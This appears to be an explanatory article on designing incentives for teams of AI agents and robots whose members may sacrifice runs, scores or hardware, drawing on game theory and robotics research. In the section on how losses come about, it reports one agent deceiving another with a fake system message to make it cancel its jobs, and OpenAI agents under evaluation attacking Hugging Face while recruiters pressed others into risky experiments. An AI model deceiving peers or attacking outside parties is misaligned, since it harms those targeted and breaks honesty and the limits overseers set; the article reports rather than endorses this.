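# Incentive design for AI agent teams with expendable roles and resources

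## What an expendable role is and what an agent can lose

An expendable role is a position in a team of AI agents whose holder takes a loss, which can be as great as the end of its own run, so that the other members gain. A run is one agent's single attempt at a task, from start to shutdown. Suppose five agents each have a different program to repair, and all five programs depend on the same undocumented service. Any agent can send the service a request that makes it print out how it works, but the request also crashes the sender's session. The printout is saved in a folder that the other four can read, and it raises each one's chance of finishing its repair from 50% to 80%. The agent that sends the request gives up its own 50% chance, but the team can then expect 3.2 finished repairs instead of 2.5.

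On those figures, an agent should send the request, but whether any agent does depends on what each one stands to gain or lose.

### The basic terms

An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions toward a goal. The five agents here are language models with access to a command line. Reward is the number that a training or scoring process assigns to what an agent did, such as 1 for a finished repair and 0 for a failed one. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that led to high reward more likely. Agents rewarded only for their own repairs will therefore tend to learn to avoid crashing their own sessions.

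Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, uses the related notion of a payoff, which is what one player gets from the combination of its own and everyone else's choices. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models, with each agent as a player. In the example, an agent that keeps working has an expected payoff of 0.5 if nobody sends the request and 0.8 if somebody else does. An agent that sends it gets 0 either way. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can do better by switching alone. In the example's only Nash equilibrium, all five agents keep working and nobody sees the printout.

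The prediction changes if the payoffs change. According to Hao and colleagues, most realistic systems have mixed motives, meaning that each agent's payoff is a weighted sum, with weight α on its private result and 1 − α on a result the team shares. If the shared result is the number of repairs the team finishes, sending the request lowers an agent's expected payoff by 0.5α through its private result and raises it by 0.7(1 − α) through the shared one. An agent therefore gains by sending whenever α is below about 0.58 and nobody else is going to send. But each of the five would still prefer that another did it, which makes this a volunteer's dilemma. If two send at once, the three survivors finish 2.4 repairs on average, slightly fewer than if nobody had sent.

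Crashing a session is an extreme loss, and many cases are milder. Suppose each of five agents can use some of its effort to write up what it has learned, which lowers its own chance of success by 5 percentage points and raises each of the other four agents' chances by 3. Each agent has a 50% chance if nobody writes and a 57% chance if all five do, but a lone agent that skips the writing has a 62% chance. Whatever the others do, an agent gains 5 points by skipping. This is a social dilemma, because each agent does better by holding back, but all do worse if all hold back. The lone skipper is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' effort without contributing.

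An operator reading the logs could easily miss the problem. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes cases where some contribute and others free ride from cases where the same incentives stop anyone from contributing. In the second kind of case, there are no free riders to find, because no one has contributed anything to benefit from. The entry also distinguishes both from coordination problems, where the parties lack information but their interests don't conflict. For example, if two agents crash themselves for the same printout without knowing about each other, a sign-up sheet may be enough to solve the problem.

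### What an agent can lose

The largest loss is the run itself, because the agent also loses everything it could still have done. The size of that loss depends on timing, since a crash costs an agent nothing if it has already handed in its repair but takes away its whole chance if it is halfway through. The same is true of physical robots. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) models robots that map hazards such as fire, mines or radiation, where the most informative path may also destroy the robot and prevent all its later observations. In the paper's grid-world simulations, planners that considered only information still collected raw information well, but planners that also weighed the risk could lose fewer robots.

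An agent can also keep running and lose only its task score. One of the five might hand in an untested repair early, giving up its score so that the others can see how long the test suite takes and which errors it reports.

An expendable resource is anything an agent holds and can use up for the group: tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and that providers usually charge for), energy, money or remaining run time. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) applies a model of human teamwork to five specialised agents that connect electronic health records. Tokens, calls to outside software and processing time take the place of human effort in the model, and an agent free-rides when it saves these resources and relies on what the others produce.

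In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether an agent would give up server time to help another. The agent had queued jobs on a shared server with just enough capacity to finish them before its deadline. A second agent then arrived and could make no progress unless the first paused or cancelled some of its jobs. Of the five models in the study, Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places in the queue, followed by GPT-5.5, though only 17 percentage points separated the most willing model from the least. Giving up server time can lead to a further loss, because the agent may then miss its own deadline and lose its score.

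Membership of the group is a further thing to lose. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* <br>

is the title of a 2026 study in which language-model agents share a simulated lake and vote on laws that the software then carries out. A law can expel a member, and the agent it names has one of the five votes. Voting oneself out is self-removal; voting another member out is peer removal. What an expelled agent forfeits depends on what comes with belonging, such as a share of the resource, access to common notes or a say in later votes.

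A robot can lose its hardware, which is an old idea in military robotics. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes small robots as affordable assets that a commander may deliberately sacrifice to speed up a mission, or send closer to a threat so that their sensors work better. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026) calculate a robot's expected loss on a route by multiplying its value by the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. On a route with three steps, each carrying a 5% risk, the expected loss is 0.3 for a robot of value 2 and 1.5 for a robot of value 10.

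### How the loss comes about

In Butler and colleagues' system, the designer decides which robots should bear losses by setting each robot's value before the mission. The planning rule then makes lower-value robots more willing to accept risk when that helps higher-value ones. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, can make this decision in the same way while the team is running.

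The queue experiment is closer to volunteering, since the second agent had no authority over the first and could only ask. But it can be unclear how voluntary an agent's offer is, because it depends partly on whoever writes the prompt. In the lake simulation, adding one sentence to the same proposed law could make self-removal, otherwise rare, nearly universal.

Other agents can also press an agent to accept the loss. When the first agent in the queue experiment refused to give way, the second occasionally tried deception. One Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and telling it to cancel its jobs as a last clean-up step. The recipients generally recognized such messages as fake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*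 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of these agents volunteered for "self-risking experiments", in which an agent risks failing its own task to gain information for others, while recruiters persuaded other agents to take part.

Whether a loss is assigned, volunteered or accepted under pressure affects whose estimate of the loss and benefit the decision depends on. A designer who assigns a loss can calculate both beforehand. An agent that volunteers relies on its own guess about what the others will gain, and an agent under pressure may rely on figures from the party that would benefit.

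### Agents with nothing to lose

Many agents end early without sacrificing anything. A subagent does one part of a job for an orchestrator and reports back. For example, one of the five repair agents might start a subagent to search a folder, read its report and shut it down. The subagent is disposable and its shutdown is routine, since it has submitted no answer of its own and has no score to give up.

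The repair agent that crashes its own session is in a different position, because a grader would have marked its work. One can check whether an agent had a score to lose by asking what result the scoring system would have recorded if it had carried on. If there would have been none, its early end is not evidence that it would give up a score for the group, however many such shutdowns the logs contain. This check covers only scores. A subagent may still hold tokens or time that it could spend on others, and a training process may give it a reward that depends on the orchestrator's result.

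### Sacrifice, exchange and costless help

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, define altruism as immediately sacrificing one's own utility for collective gain, unlike cooperation, which can be a selfish long-term strategy. They placed 225 agents in a simulated city of nine blocks, where residents are most satisfied when their block is half full. They classified each move by whether it raised, lowered or did not change the agent's own satisfaction and the city's total, and counted it as a sacrifice if it lowered the agent's satisfaction but raised the total. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, consistently favoured the total even when this lowered their own satisfaction. By default, o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first, but they did so less once the agents had a public message board. However, the instructions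 told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the city's total, so some of the apparent altruism may be obedience.

Classifying moves one at a time cannot detect an exchange, because an agent that gives away tokens today expecting to get them back tomorrow looks the same as one that expects nothing back. Christopher King argued in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* (August 2026) that agents can strike a bargain even when the end of a run seems to rule out repayment. If the five repair agents draw lots before they start, and the loser must send the request, each has a four-in-five chance of an 80% success rate. That gives each agent a 64% chance of success overall, against 50% with no draw, so even a purely selfish agent would agree to the draw.

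After the draw, the loser can still break the deal and keep its 50% chance, so the bargain holds only if something binds the loser. King replied that a rational agent would act as though it had committed itself in advance, and that training would reinforce the habit. Readers objected that the agents in the July incident had no way to bind themselves and no future rounds. One also pointed out that many common forms of reinforcement learning favour agents that choose whatever is best from the present moment on. King conceded the point and now finds the behaviour "a bit mysterious". A designer who wants such a bargain should therefore build in enforcement, for instance by having the software send the request for whichever agent loses the draw.

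Help that an agent can give without losing anything raises none of these difficulties. For example, an agent that has already submitted its repair gives up nothing that counts toward its score by leaving its notes in the shared folder. The results of Cassel and colleagues suggest that such help is a poor guide to what an agent will do when helping means giving something up. Grok gave up its place in the queue most readily but almost never comforted a subagent that had received abusive code reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 comforted such subagents most often, but it was in the lower cluster when the help offered was server time.

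### Whose cost

"Cost to the agent", or private cost, means a loss measured in the agent's own reward or resources, or against the goal in its instructions. It implies nothing about feelings. Biologists use the word "altruism" in a similar way. *Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it by costs and benefits in expected offspring, whether or not the organism intends to help. Cassel and colleagues call it "uncertain and contested" whether language models have any welfare to lose. The motive can also be unclear, since an agent that treats the whole group as itself may not be giving anything up from its own point of view, but the repair team's arithmetic is the same either way.

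The operator's gains and losses are separate from the agents'. A disposable subagent with no score can run up a large bill, while an agent that forfeits its entire score may cost the operator a few cents and a rerun. Group benefit is also separate from the operator's benefit. It counts only the combined gain to all the other members, which may come at the expense of the operator or outsiders.

The repair team's designer first has to decide whether the printout is worth a crashed session, for the operator as well as the team. The designer then has to work out which agent, if any, will send the request under the current payoffs. If no agent would send it, or three would at once, the designer has to find a reward, a payment or a budget that leads exactly one agent to send it. Finally, the designer has to check, in tests and then in use, that one agent does send it and that the others finish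 more repairs as a result.

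## Deciding when a loss is worth the gain to the group

According to Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in the 1960s, natural selection favours helping another at a loss to oneself when c < rb. Here c is the helper's loss, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more alike their genes are than those of two random members of the population.

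In the repair team, c is the 0.5 expected repairs that the sender gives up, and b is the 1.2 that the other four gain together. Sending the request passes the test if r is above about 0.42, meaning the agent values a teammate's repair at more than 42% of its own. An agent with mixed motives that puts a weight of 1 − α on the team's result values each teammate's repair at 1 − α of its own, so this is the same condition as α below 0.58.

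### A test with evolving robots

Testing the rule in animals is difficult because researchers can rarely measure c and b. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by simulating robots and setting both values themselves. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot could keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven split a reward of b. A small neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of its connections, including those that determined whether it shared.

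The experimenters tested five ratios of c to b and five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, which they set by varying the number of clones in each group. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Robots that earned more reward passed on their genes more often. The robots all looked the same and had no memory of past encounters, so they could not favour relatives or reciprocate help.

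Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b, and rare wherever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but populations came to differ widely in how much they shared. The rule predicts this, because at that point sharing makes no difference to how well a robot's genes spread. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and genes interacted, which breaks assumptions behind Hamilton's original version.

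However, the robots had an advantage that agent teams lack, because each shared item was worth b no matter how many others the group shared. In the repair team, for example, a second copy of the same printout is worth nothing.

The experiment also tested which behaviour evolves, and this can differ from what is best for the group. When relatedness was 0.25 and c was three-quarters of b, sharing almost died out, although each shared item gave the group a third more reward than an item a robot kept. A designer who wants the largest total reward should therefore set r to 1, so that everyone's gains count equally.

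### Replacing relatedness with value

*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) applies Hamilton's rule to robot teams. It replaces offspring with progress toward a goal, and genetic relatedness with the importance of a teammate's task divided by that of the robot's own. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can be greater than 1, so a robot may give more weight to a teammate's gain than to its own.

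In a simulation, two robots had to swap places and would normally have blocked each other's way. With the rule in place, they got past each other. When one robot was less important, it backed away from its goal and took the longer detour.

Butler and Egerstedt assumed that the importance values were known. They also acknowledged that the units in this example did not match, because the cost was a rate of progress and the benefit was a change in that rate. The designer of a language-model team faces the same problem when one agent uses tokens to raise another's chance of success. The designer can compare the tokens with the gain only after converting both into one unit, such as finished repairs or dollars.

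Hamilton's rule can also apply between teams. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025), a team gives a robot to another team only if the whole system gains. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) extends this to robots with different abilities and assigns each robot its own cost of moving.

### A rule for robots in hazardous terrain

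Butler and colleagues built the idea into a planner for robots exploring dangerous ground. Each robot has a utility, a number that measures how good a plan is for that robot. It equals the information the robot gathers, minus a penalty for covering the same ground as its teammates, minus its expected loss (its value times its summed failure probabilities). Part of the failure probability comes from known hazards, and the rest comes from uncertainty, which shrinks wherever a robot has already been. The first robot to enter unexplored ground therefore lowers the risk for those that follow.

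Before changing its route, a robot calculates how much utility it would lose and how much each teammate would gain. It multiplies each teammate's gain by a relatedness weight, which is the teammate's value divided by the robot's own value. It accepts the change if its loss is smaller than the sum of these weighted gains.

Suppose a cheap robot has a value of 1 and an expensive one has a value of 4. The cheap robot weights its teammate's utility by 4, so it accepts a private loss of 3 to give the expensive robot a gain of 1, which it counts as 4. The expensive robot weights its teammate's utility by only ¼, so it accepts the same loss only if the cheap robot gains more than 12. In the first case, the two robots' utilities add up to 2 less than before, so the change counts as an improvement only because the expensive robot's utility carries more weight.

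#### Why the robots' choices fit together

The paper proves that robots using these weights all improve the same group score, which multiplies each robot's utility by its value and adds up the results. The cheap robot's choice changes this score by (1 × −3) + (4 × 1) = +1.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a robot changes its route, its weighted total changes by its own gain or loss, plus each teammate's gain or loss multiplied by the ratio of that teammate's value to the robot's own. Multiplying this change by the robot's own value gives exactly the change in the group score. Game theorists call a score with this property a weighted potential. Every change a robot accepts raises the score, so robots that take turns updating their routes never return to an earlier combination of routes. They don't need a central planner, but they must share their planned routes and be able to calculate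 one another's utilities.

The score may stop rising before the robots reach the best plan. The paper's optimality theorem assumes that the score is strictly concave in all the robots' routes together, which roughly means it has a single peak. Under that assumption, the plan with the highest score is the only one in which no robot can do better by changing only its own route. That plan is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would make one robot better off without making another worse off.

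Without joint concavity, the robots can get stuck. Suppose one robot covers the north of a site and another the south, for a score of 10, and swapping places would raise the score to 12. If either moves alone, both end up in the same half and the score falls to 6, so neither will move.

Hazards easily create this problem. A robot may be able to pass a fire safely on the left or right, but a route halfway between goes through the flames. This can't happen on a single hill, where a point midway between two good ones is never worse than both. The simulated hazards in the paper are bumps that a robot can pass on either side, so the theorem does not guarantee the best plan for those simulations.

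Pareto-optimality is also a weak guarantee. The theorem holds for any positive values the designer enters, so a plan can be Pareto-optimal under those values even if the designer has badly misjudged what a robot is worth.

#### Simulation and hardware results

Butler and colleagues simulated four robots exploring a rectangular area with two hazards, each planning four points ahead. They compared their altruistic planner with a selfish one in which each robot considered only its own utility, running 50 trials for each of five combinations of robot values and risk tolerances. The two planners reduced uncertainty about the map by similar amounts. The most consistent difference was that the altruistic robots stayed further apart and so duplicated less work. When the robots had high or mixed values, the altruistic planner also lowered the team's value-weighted risk. In an example run with two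 robots of value 40 and two of value 15, the lower-value pair did more of the exploring near hazards.

These results do not show whether weighting teammates by value works better than counting them equally, because the only comparison was with selfish robots. The trials differed only in small random changes to the starting routes, so they provide little evidence about performance on other terrain.

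The team then ran the planner on wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a test arena at the University of California, Irvine. The robots followed their planned routes in real time while a separate safety controller kept them from colliding or leaving the arena. The test shows the planner is fast enough for real robots, but the hazards were contours on a projected map, so no robot was in danger.

### What the score does to a robot labelled cheap

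The group score weights the risk to each robot by the square of the robot's value, because the value multiplies the risk inside the robot's own utility and then multiplies that whole utility in the group sum. For the robots with values of 40 and 15, the same risk counts about 7 times as much for the first robot, although that robot is worth only 2.7 times as much as the second.

This can lead a robot to accept a bad trade. Suppose the cheap robot could take on a 40% risk of destruction to spare the expensive one a 5% risk. If the values are replacement costs, the team would be accepting an expected loss of 0.4 to avoid one of 0.2. But the cheap robot multiplies its teammate's gain of 0.2 by 4, gets 0.8, and accepts.

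A discovery by the cheap robot also adds only a quarter as much to the score as the same discovery by the expensive one, because the score multiplies information by the robot's value once. If all the robots are filling in one shared map, there is no good reason for this difference.

A designer might want the squaring if losing an expensive robot would do far more harm than its price reflects. If the values are only prices, the easiest correction is to set every relatedness weight to 1. The expensive robot still gets more protection, since each percentage point of risk to it adds four times as much expected loss, but the cheap robot now turns down the 40% risk.

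Some planners give robots no individual values. *Learning Coordinated Maneuver in Adversarial Environments* (Hu, Limbu et al., 2024) studies robots crossing zones where adversaries threaten them. A robot can slow down or stop to guard the others, which lowers their risk but delays its own arrival. The planner adds up risk and travel time across the team. For example, if a guard halves a risk score of 10 for each of three teammates, it lowers the total by 15, so stopping is worthwhile if it adds less than 15 to the guard's own risk and travel time.

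### Planning by expected survivors

*The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) takes another approach, planning routes that visit as many sites as possible while keeping every robot's chance of survival above a chosen minimum. In a small example with five sites and a minimum of 75%, the expected number of sites visited was 3.88 with one robot and 4.905 with two. A third robot could therefore add less than 0.1 of a site, however much risk it took. The planner accounts for this by choosing routes one robot at a time and crediting each new robot only for sites that the earlier ones may have failed to reach.

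Simon, Richley and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment*, dropped the minimum and accepted that one robot might bear much more risk than another. Their method searches for plans in which any increase in expected reward would mean fewer expected survivors, and a person then chooses among them. For three robots photographing art in a model of the San Diego Museum of Art, it found 167 such plans. In the most cautious of the four illustrated plans, one robot visits the best galleries in a safer part of the ground floor. In the boldest, all three robots take overlapping routes, so the team still gets most of the pictures if one robot is lost.

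These rules can give different answers about whether to sacrifice a robot. The table shows three plans for a team with one robot of value 4 and two of value 1.

| Plan | Survival chance, expensive robot | Survival chances, cheap robots | Expected sites visited | Expected survivors | Expected loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stay downstairs | 95% | 95%, 95% | 6 | 2.85 | 0.30 |
| One cheap robot goes upstairs | 95% | 95%, 40% | 9 | 2.30 | 0.85 |
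| All share the work upstairs | 80% | 80%, 80% | 9 | 2.40 | 1.20 |

With a minimum survival chance of 75%, Jorgensen and colleagues' method rules out sending one cheap robot upstairs and selects sharing the work. Simon and colleagues' method also rules out sending one cheap robot, because sharing the work reaches as many sites with more survivors, and it leaves a person to choose between the other two plans. But if the values are accurate, sending one cheap robot is better than sharing the work, since it reaches the same number of sites at a lower expected loss.

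#### Putting a price on a lost robot

A planner can also subtract a penalty for risk from the information that a route provides. In a 2026 paper on hazardous exploration, Srivastava and colleagues showed that a robot should switch from a riskier route to a safer one when the penalty reaches the extra information from the riskier route divided by the extra risk. If one route offers 5 units of information at a 30% risk of failure and another offers 3 units at 5%, the robot should switch at a penalty of 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 units per lost robot.

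The penalty for losing a robot should include the work it could still have done. If a surviving robot would gather 10 more units later in the mission, the safer route is better. Vielfaure, Arseneault and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *DORA* that leaving a dangerous area unexplored can help the whole team, because every failure leaves fewer robots to do the work. Their exploration system gives avoiding risk twice the weight of exploring new ground.

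Srivastava and colleagues also let the planner distort probabilities as people tend to. One setting exaggerates small risks and is meant to make robots more cautious, but it can have the opposite effect. With their formula set to 0.5, a 5% risk counts as about 18%, while a 30% risk counts as about 33%. This shrinks the gap between the two routes from 25 percentage points to about 16. If the information scores stay the same, the penalty at which a robot switches routes rises from 8 units to nearly 13. A robot with a penalty of 10 would therefore switch from the safer route to the riskier one.

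### When the figures are wrong

#### Wrong values

Butler and colleagues' score squares value, so mistakes in the values have a large effect. In the earlier example, the less valuable robot would accept up to 16 times as much risk as it spared its teammate. If its true value is 2 instead of 1, the limit should be only 4 times. The robot would then wrongly accept the 40% risk, which is 8 times the 5% risk it removes.

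A robot's value can also change during a mission. *Multi-Agent Sensor Data Collection with Attrition Risk* (Hudack and Oh) covers planning for robots that cannot communicate, so losing one also means losing the data it has collected. A robot whose loss would have mattered little at the start may be carrying the only copy of an important measurement on the way back.

#### Overestimated benefits

Relatedness weights above 1 magnify any error in the expected benefit. The cheap robot accepted a loss of 3 because it expected its teammate to gain 1, which it weighted by 4. If the true gain is 0.7, the weighted benefit is 2.8 and the robot should refuse.

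Even with a weight of 1, the repair team's printout has to raise each remaining agent's chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points to justify the crash. If it raises them by only 10 points, the team loses 0.5 expected repairs and gains only 0.4. The designer should also compare the crash with other ways of getting the same benefit, such as a shared reserve, which can make the loss unnecessary.

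The benefit of a loss is especially easy to overestimate when the loss is supposed to provide information. Otte and Sofge considered a team of robots that cannot communicate and can detect a hazard only by being destroyed by it. The team has to infer where the hazards are from which robots return.

In *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments*, Srivastava, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025) simulated searches for hazards with two kinds of robot. "Disposable explorers" had a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, while expensive robots had a 1% chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a 15-step route contains a single hazard, which destroys 90% of the robots that reach it. Even with no hazard, a disposable explorer has only a 21% chance of finishing. Losing one raises the estimated chance of a hazard only from 50% to 55%, whereas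 losing an expensive robot would raise it to 87%. If the disposable explorer returns, the estimate falls to 9%, so the team learns much more from its return than from its loss.

Shorter trips reduce this problem, because a robot has less time to break down for unrelated reasons. A disposable explorer has a 48% chance of completing seven steps without a breakdown, but only a 2.5% chance of completing 35. When the simulated teams were limited to 105 robot-steps in total, 15 robots taking seven steps each mapped the hazards faster and more thoroughly than three robots taking 35 each.

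#### Using the same robot repeatedly

A rule that favours sending the cheapest robot tends to send the same one every time. Each trip may look worthwhile on its own, but a robot that takes a 10% risk of being lost on each of ten trips has a 35% chance of surviving them all. Butler and colleagues' planner looks four points ahead and then plans again, so it does not track a robot's total risk over a mission.

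The expected loss from risking a robot should also include what the robot could have done later. Suppose a robot worth 1 has a 10% chance of being lost on a trip that would bring the group a benefit of 0.2. Counting only the robot's own value, the expected loss is 0.1, and the trip is worthwhile. If the team will need that same robot tomorrow for a job worth 2, the risk adds another 0.2 to the expected loss. The total is then 0.3, which is more than the benefit, so the robot should stay behind.

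A team faces the same problem when a second repair agent crashes. Suppose that after the first printout, another request would crash its sender but produce a different document that raises the other three agents' chances of a repair from 80% to 90%. The sender would give up its own 80% chance to add only 0.3 expected repairs among the other three. A planner still using the original figures would wrongly expect to give up 0.5 repairs and gain 0.9. The designer has to recalculate both the expected loss and the expected gain after every crash.

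## Predicting whether anyone will take the costly role

Even when one agent's loss is clearly worth it for the group, every agent may wait for another to take it. Suppose five agents share a test server that has hung. Any of them can restart it by spending 10,000 tokens, and a working server saves each agent, including the one that restarts it, 50,000 tokens. A selfish agent should restart the server if nobody else will, but it would do better if a teammate did.

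*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game. Each of N players decides whether to volunteer at a cost c. If at least one volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b > c. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. The game does not describe purely selfish repair agents, because the agent that crashes its session gets nothing from the printout.

### Why larger teams fail more often

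The server team has five equilibria in which one agent restarts the server and the other four do nothing. But if the agents are identical and decide at the same moment without talking, they have no way to settle on one of the five. The only equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy is a mixed one, where each agent volunteers with the same probability.

An agent will randomise only if both choices pay equally well, since otherwise it would always pick the better one. Volunteering pays b − c for certain. Let q be the probability that an agent abstains. Abstaining pays b unless all N − 1 teammates also abstain, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The two choices therefore pay the same when

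b − c = b − b × q^(N−1)

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, so each agent abstains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that nobody volunteers is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). For the server, c/b is 0.2.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Chance that exactly one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% |
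| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 32% |

Adding agents makes failure more likely. In equilibrium, q^(N−1) = c/b, so the chance that all of an agent's teammates abstain is 20%, however large the team is. When they do, the team gets the benefit only if the agent itself restarts. In a pair, each agent abstains 20% of the time, so the team fails 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. In a large team, each agent almost always abstains, so the risk of failure approaches 20%. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also occurs when reviewers each skip a check because another might make it.

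Even when the server gets restarted, two or more agents have often spent tokens on restarting it. Each agent's expected payoff is b − c, or 40,000 tokens, which it could have guaranteed by restarting the server itself. Diekmann noted that players gain nothing on average from the chance to free-ride.

Diekmann also considered a solution called superrationality, in which players who expect to reason alike choose the probability that would be best if all of them used it. Each of the five agents would then volunteer 55% of the time, and the risk of failure would drop to about 2%. But this is not an equilibrium. If an agent expected its four teammates to behave this way, the chance that all of them abstain would be only 4%. Volunteering would use 10,000 tokens to avoid an expected loss of 2,000, so the agent should abstain. He concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only if the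 players can talk freely.

People follow the formula only loosely. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports an experiment with 252 students in Zurich. A "thief" could take 50 units from each of two or five victims, and any victim could pay 25 to recover everyone's money. The formula predicts that each victim will pay 50% of the time in groups of two and 16% in groups of five, but the actual rates were 47% and 24%. Because people in the larger groups paid more often than predicted, the chance that at least one victim paid did not fall significantly, whereas the formula predicted a drop from 75% to 58%. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a one-shot experiment with groups of 3 to about 100, in which volunteering did not steadily decline as groups grew and a higher cost reduced it only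 in the smallest groups.

### Unequal costs and named volunteers

Oddly, in the mixed equilibrium, the agent that needs more tokens to do the task volunteers more often. Suppose agent A can restart the server for 10,000 tokens and agent B for 20,000. A is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining only if B abstains 20% of the time, and B is indifferent only if A abstains 40% of the time. B therefore volunteers 80% of the time and A 60%.

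Przepiorka and Diekmann point out that this equilibrium is unstable. In the stable outcome, only the player with the most to gain after costs volunteers. In a second version of their experiment, recovering the money cost one victim 25 and the others 35. The victim with the lower cost acted 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, while the others rarely did. In the last five of 15 rounds, those rates were 90% and 84%. A small cost difference that everyone could see was enough to coordinate most groups, but the groups of five needed practice, which agents facing a problem once will not get.

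Copies of one model with equal budgets have no such difference between them. A designer can create one by giving one agent a larger budget and telling the whole team, or can simply name the volunteer in everyone's instructions. No agent then gains by departing from the plan, whatever the size of the team, because the teammates have no reason to volunteer as well and the named agent prefers b − c to nothing. The remaining danger is that the named agent may have stalled. If that happens 5% of the time, an equally reliable backup that steps in after a timeout reduces the risk that nobody acts to 0.25%, provided the two fail independently.

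Naming a volunteer only decides who goes first. A selfish repair agent would still refuse to crash its session, just as it would after losing a draw, unless the designer changed its payoffs or enforced the choice.

### When a contribution is decisive

Many team efforts need more than one volunteer. In a linear public goods game, each of N players decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by m and split equally among all players, whatever they put in. A player who contributes one unit gets back m/N. If m is between 1 and N, the game is a social dilemma, and each player does best by giving nothing. With five players, 5 tokens each and m = 1.5, a player gets back only 0.3 tokens for each one contributed. Everyone finishes with 7.5 tokens if all give everything and with 5 if nobody gives.

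Each token adds the same amount to this pool however much the others have given, so no single contribution is decisive. We would therefore predict that nobody contributes in a single round, and naming a contributor does not change this. Free-riding is even harder to prevent when teammates cannot see one another's effort.

The collective-risk dilemma adds a threshold. In the standard version, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. Players keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, there is a probability p that they all lose it. A team of agents would face this dilemma if its members had to pool enough tokens for a backup before a risky migration.

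Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, worked out when a player gains by contributing. Suppose the other five players will give 100 units, so that one player's 20 units decide the outcome. The player keeps 20 for certain if it gives them. If it gives nothing, it keeps all 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of losing them. That is worth 4 units on average if the risk is 90% and 28 if it is 30%. In general, a player should give up to p × 40 units when its contribution is decisive. Anything it gives is wasted if the others give only 60, because even all 40 of its units cannot save the pool, or if they give 120, because the pool is already safe.

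This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. At any risk below 100%, it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because no player can reach the target alone. If the risk is at least 50%, there are also equilibria in which the pool reaches exactly 120 and no player gives more than p × 40. Below 50%, the group does better if everyone keeps their money and takes the risk.

The calculation changes late in the game because a player cannot recover what it has already contributed. A player who has given 2 units in each of nine rounds has 22 left. If a final contribution of 2 units would be decisive, it is worth making at any risk above about 9%. At a 90% risk, it is worth making even if the player thinks the chance of being decisive is only one in nine.

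One player's contribution is less likely to be decisive in a larger group, meaning that the group would miss its threshold without it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler threshold game in which contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1, and everyone gains 2 if at least half the group contributes. A player expects to gain from contributing only if the chance of being decisive is above 50%. If each of the other players has a 50% chance of contributing, that chance is 37.5% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64.

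### Promises to volunteer

Diekmann's way out of the volunteer's dilemma is communication, so a designer might let agents announce what they will do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such announcements help. In its version of the dilemma, a volunteer gets $0, and a player who abstains gets $1 if someone else volunteers and −$5 if nobody does. Here c/b is 1/6, so the expected failure rate in the mixed equilibrium without announcements is 7% with three agents and 14% with ten.

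The researchers tested nine models one at a time. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its private choice, and repeated this for every combination of announcements in groups of three to ten. They also prompted each model to maximise its own payout.

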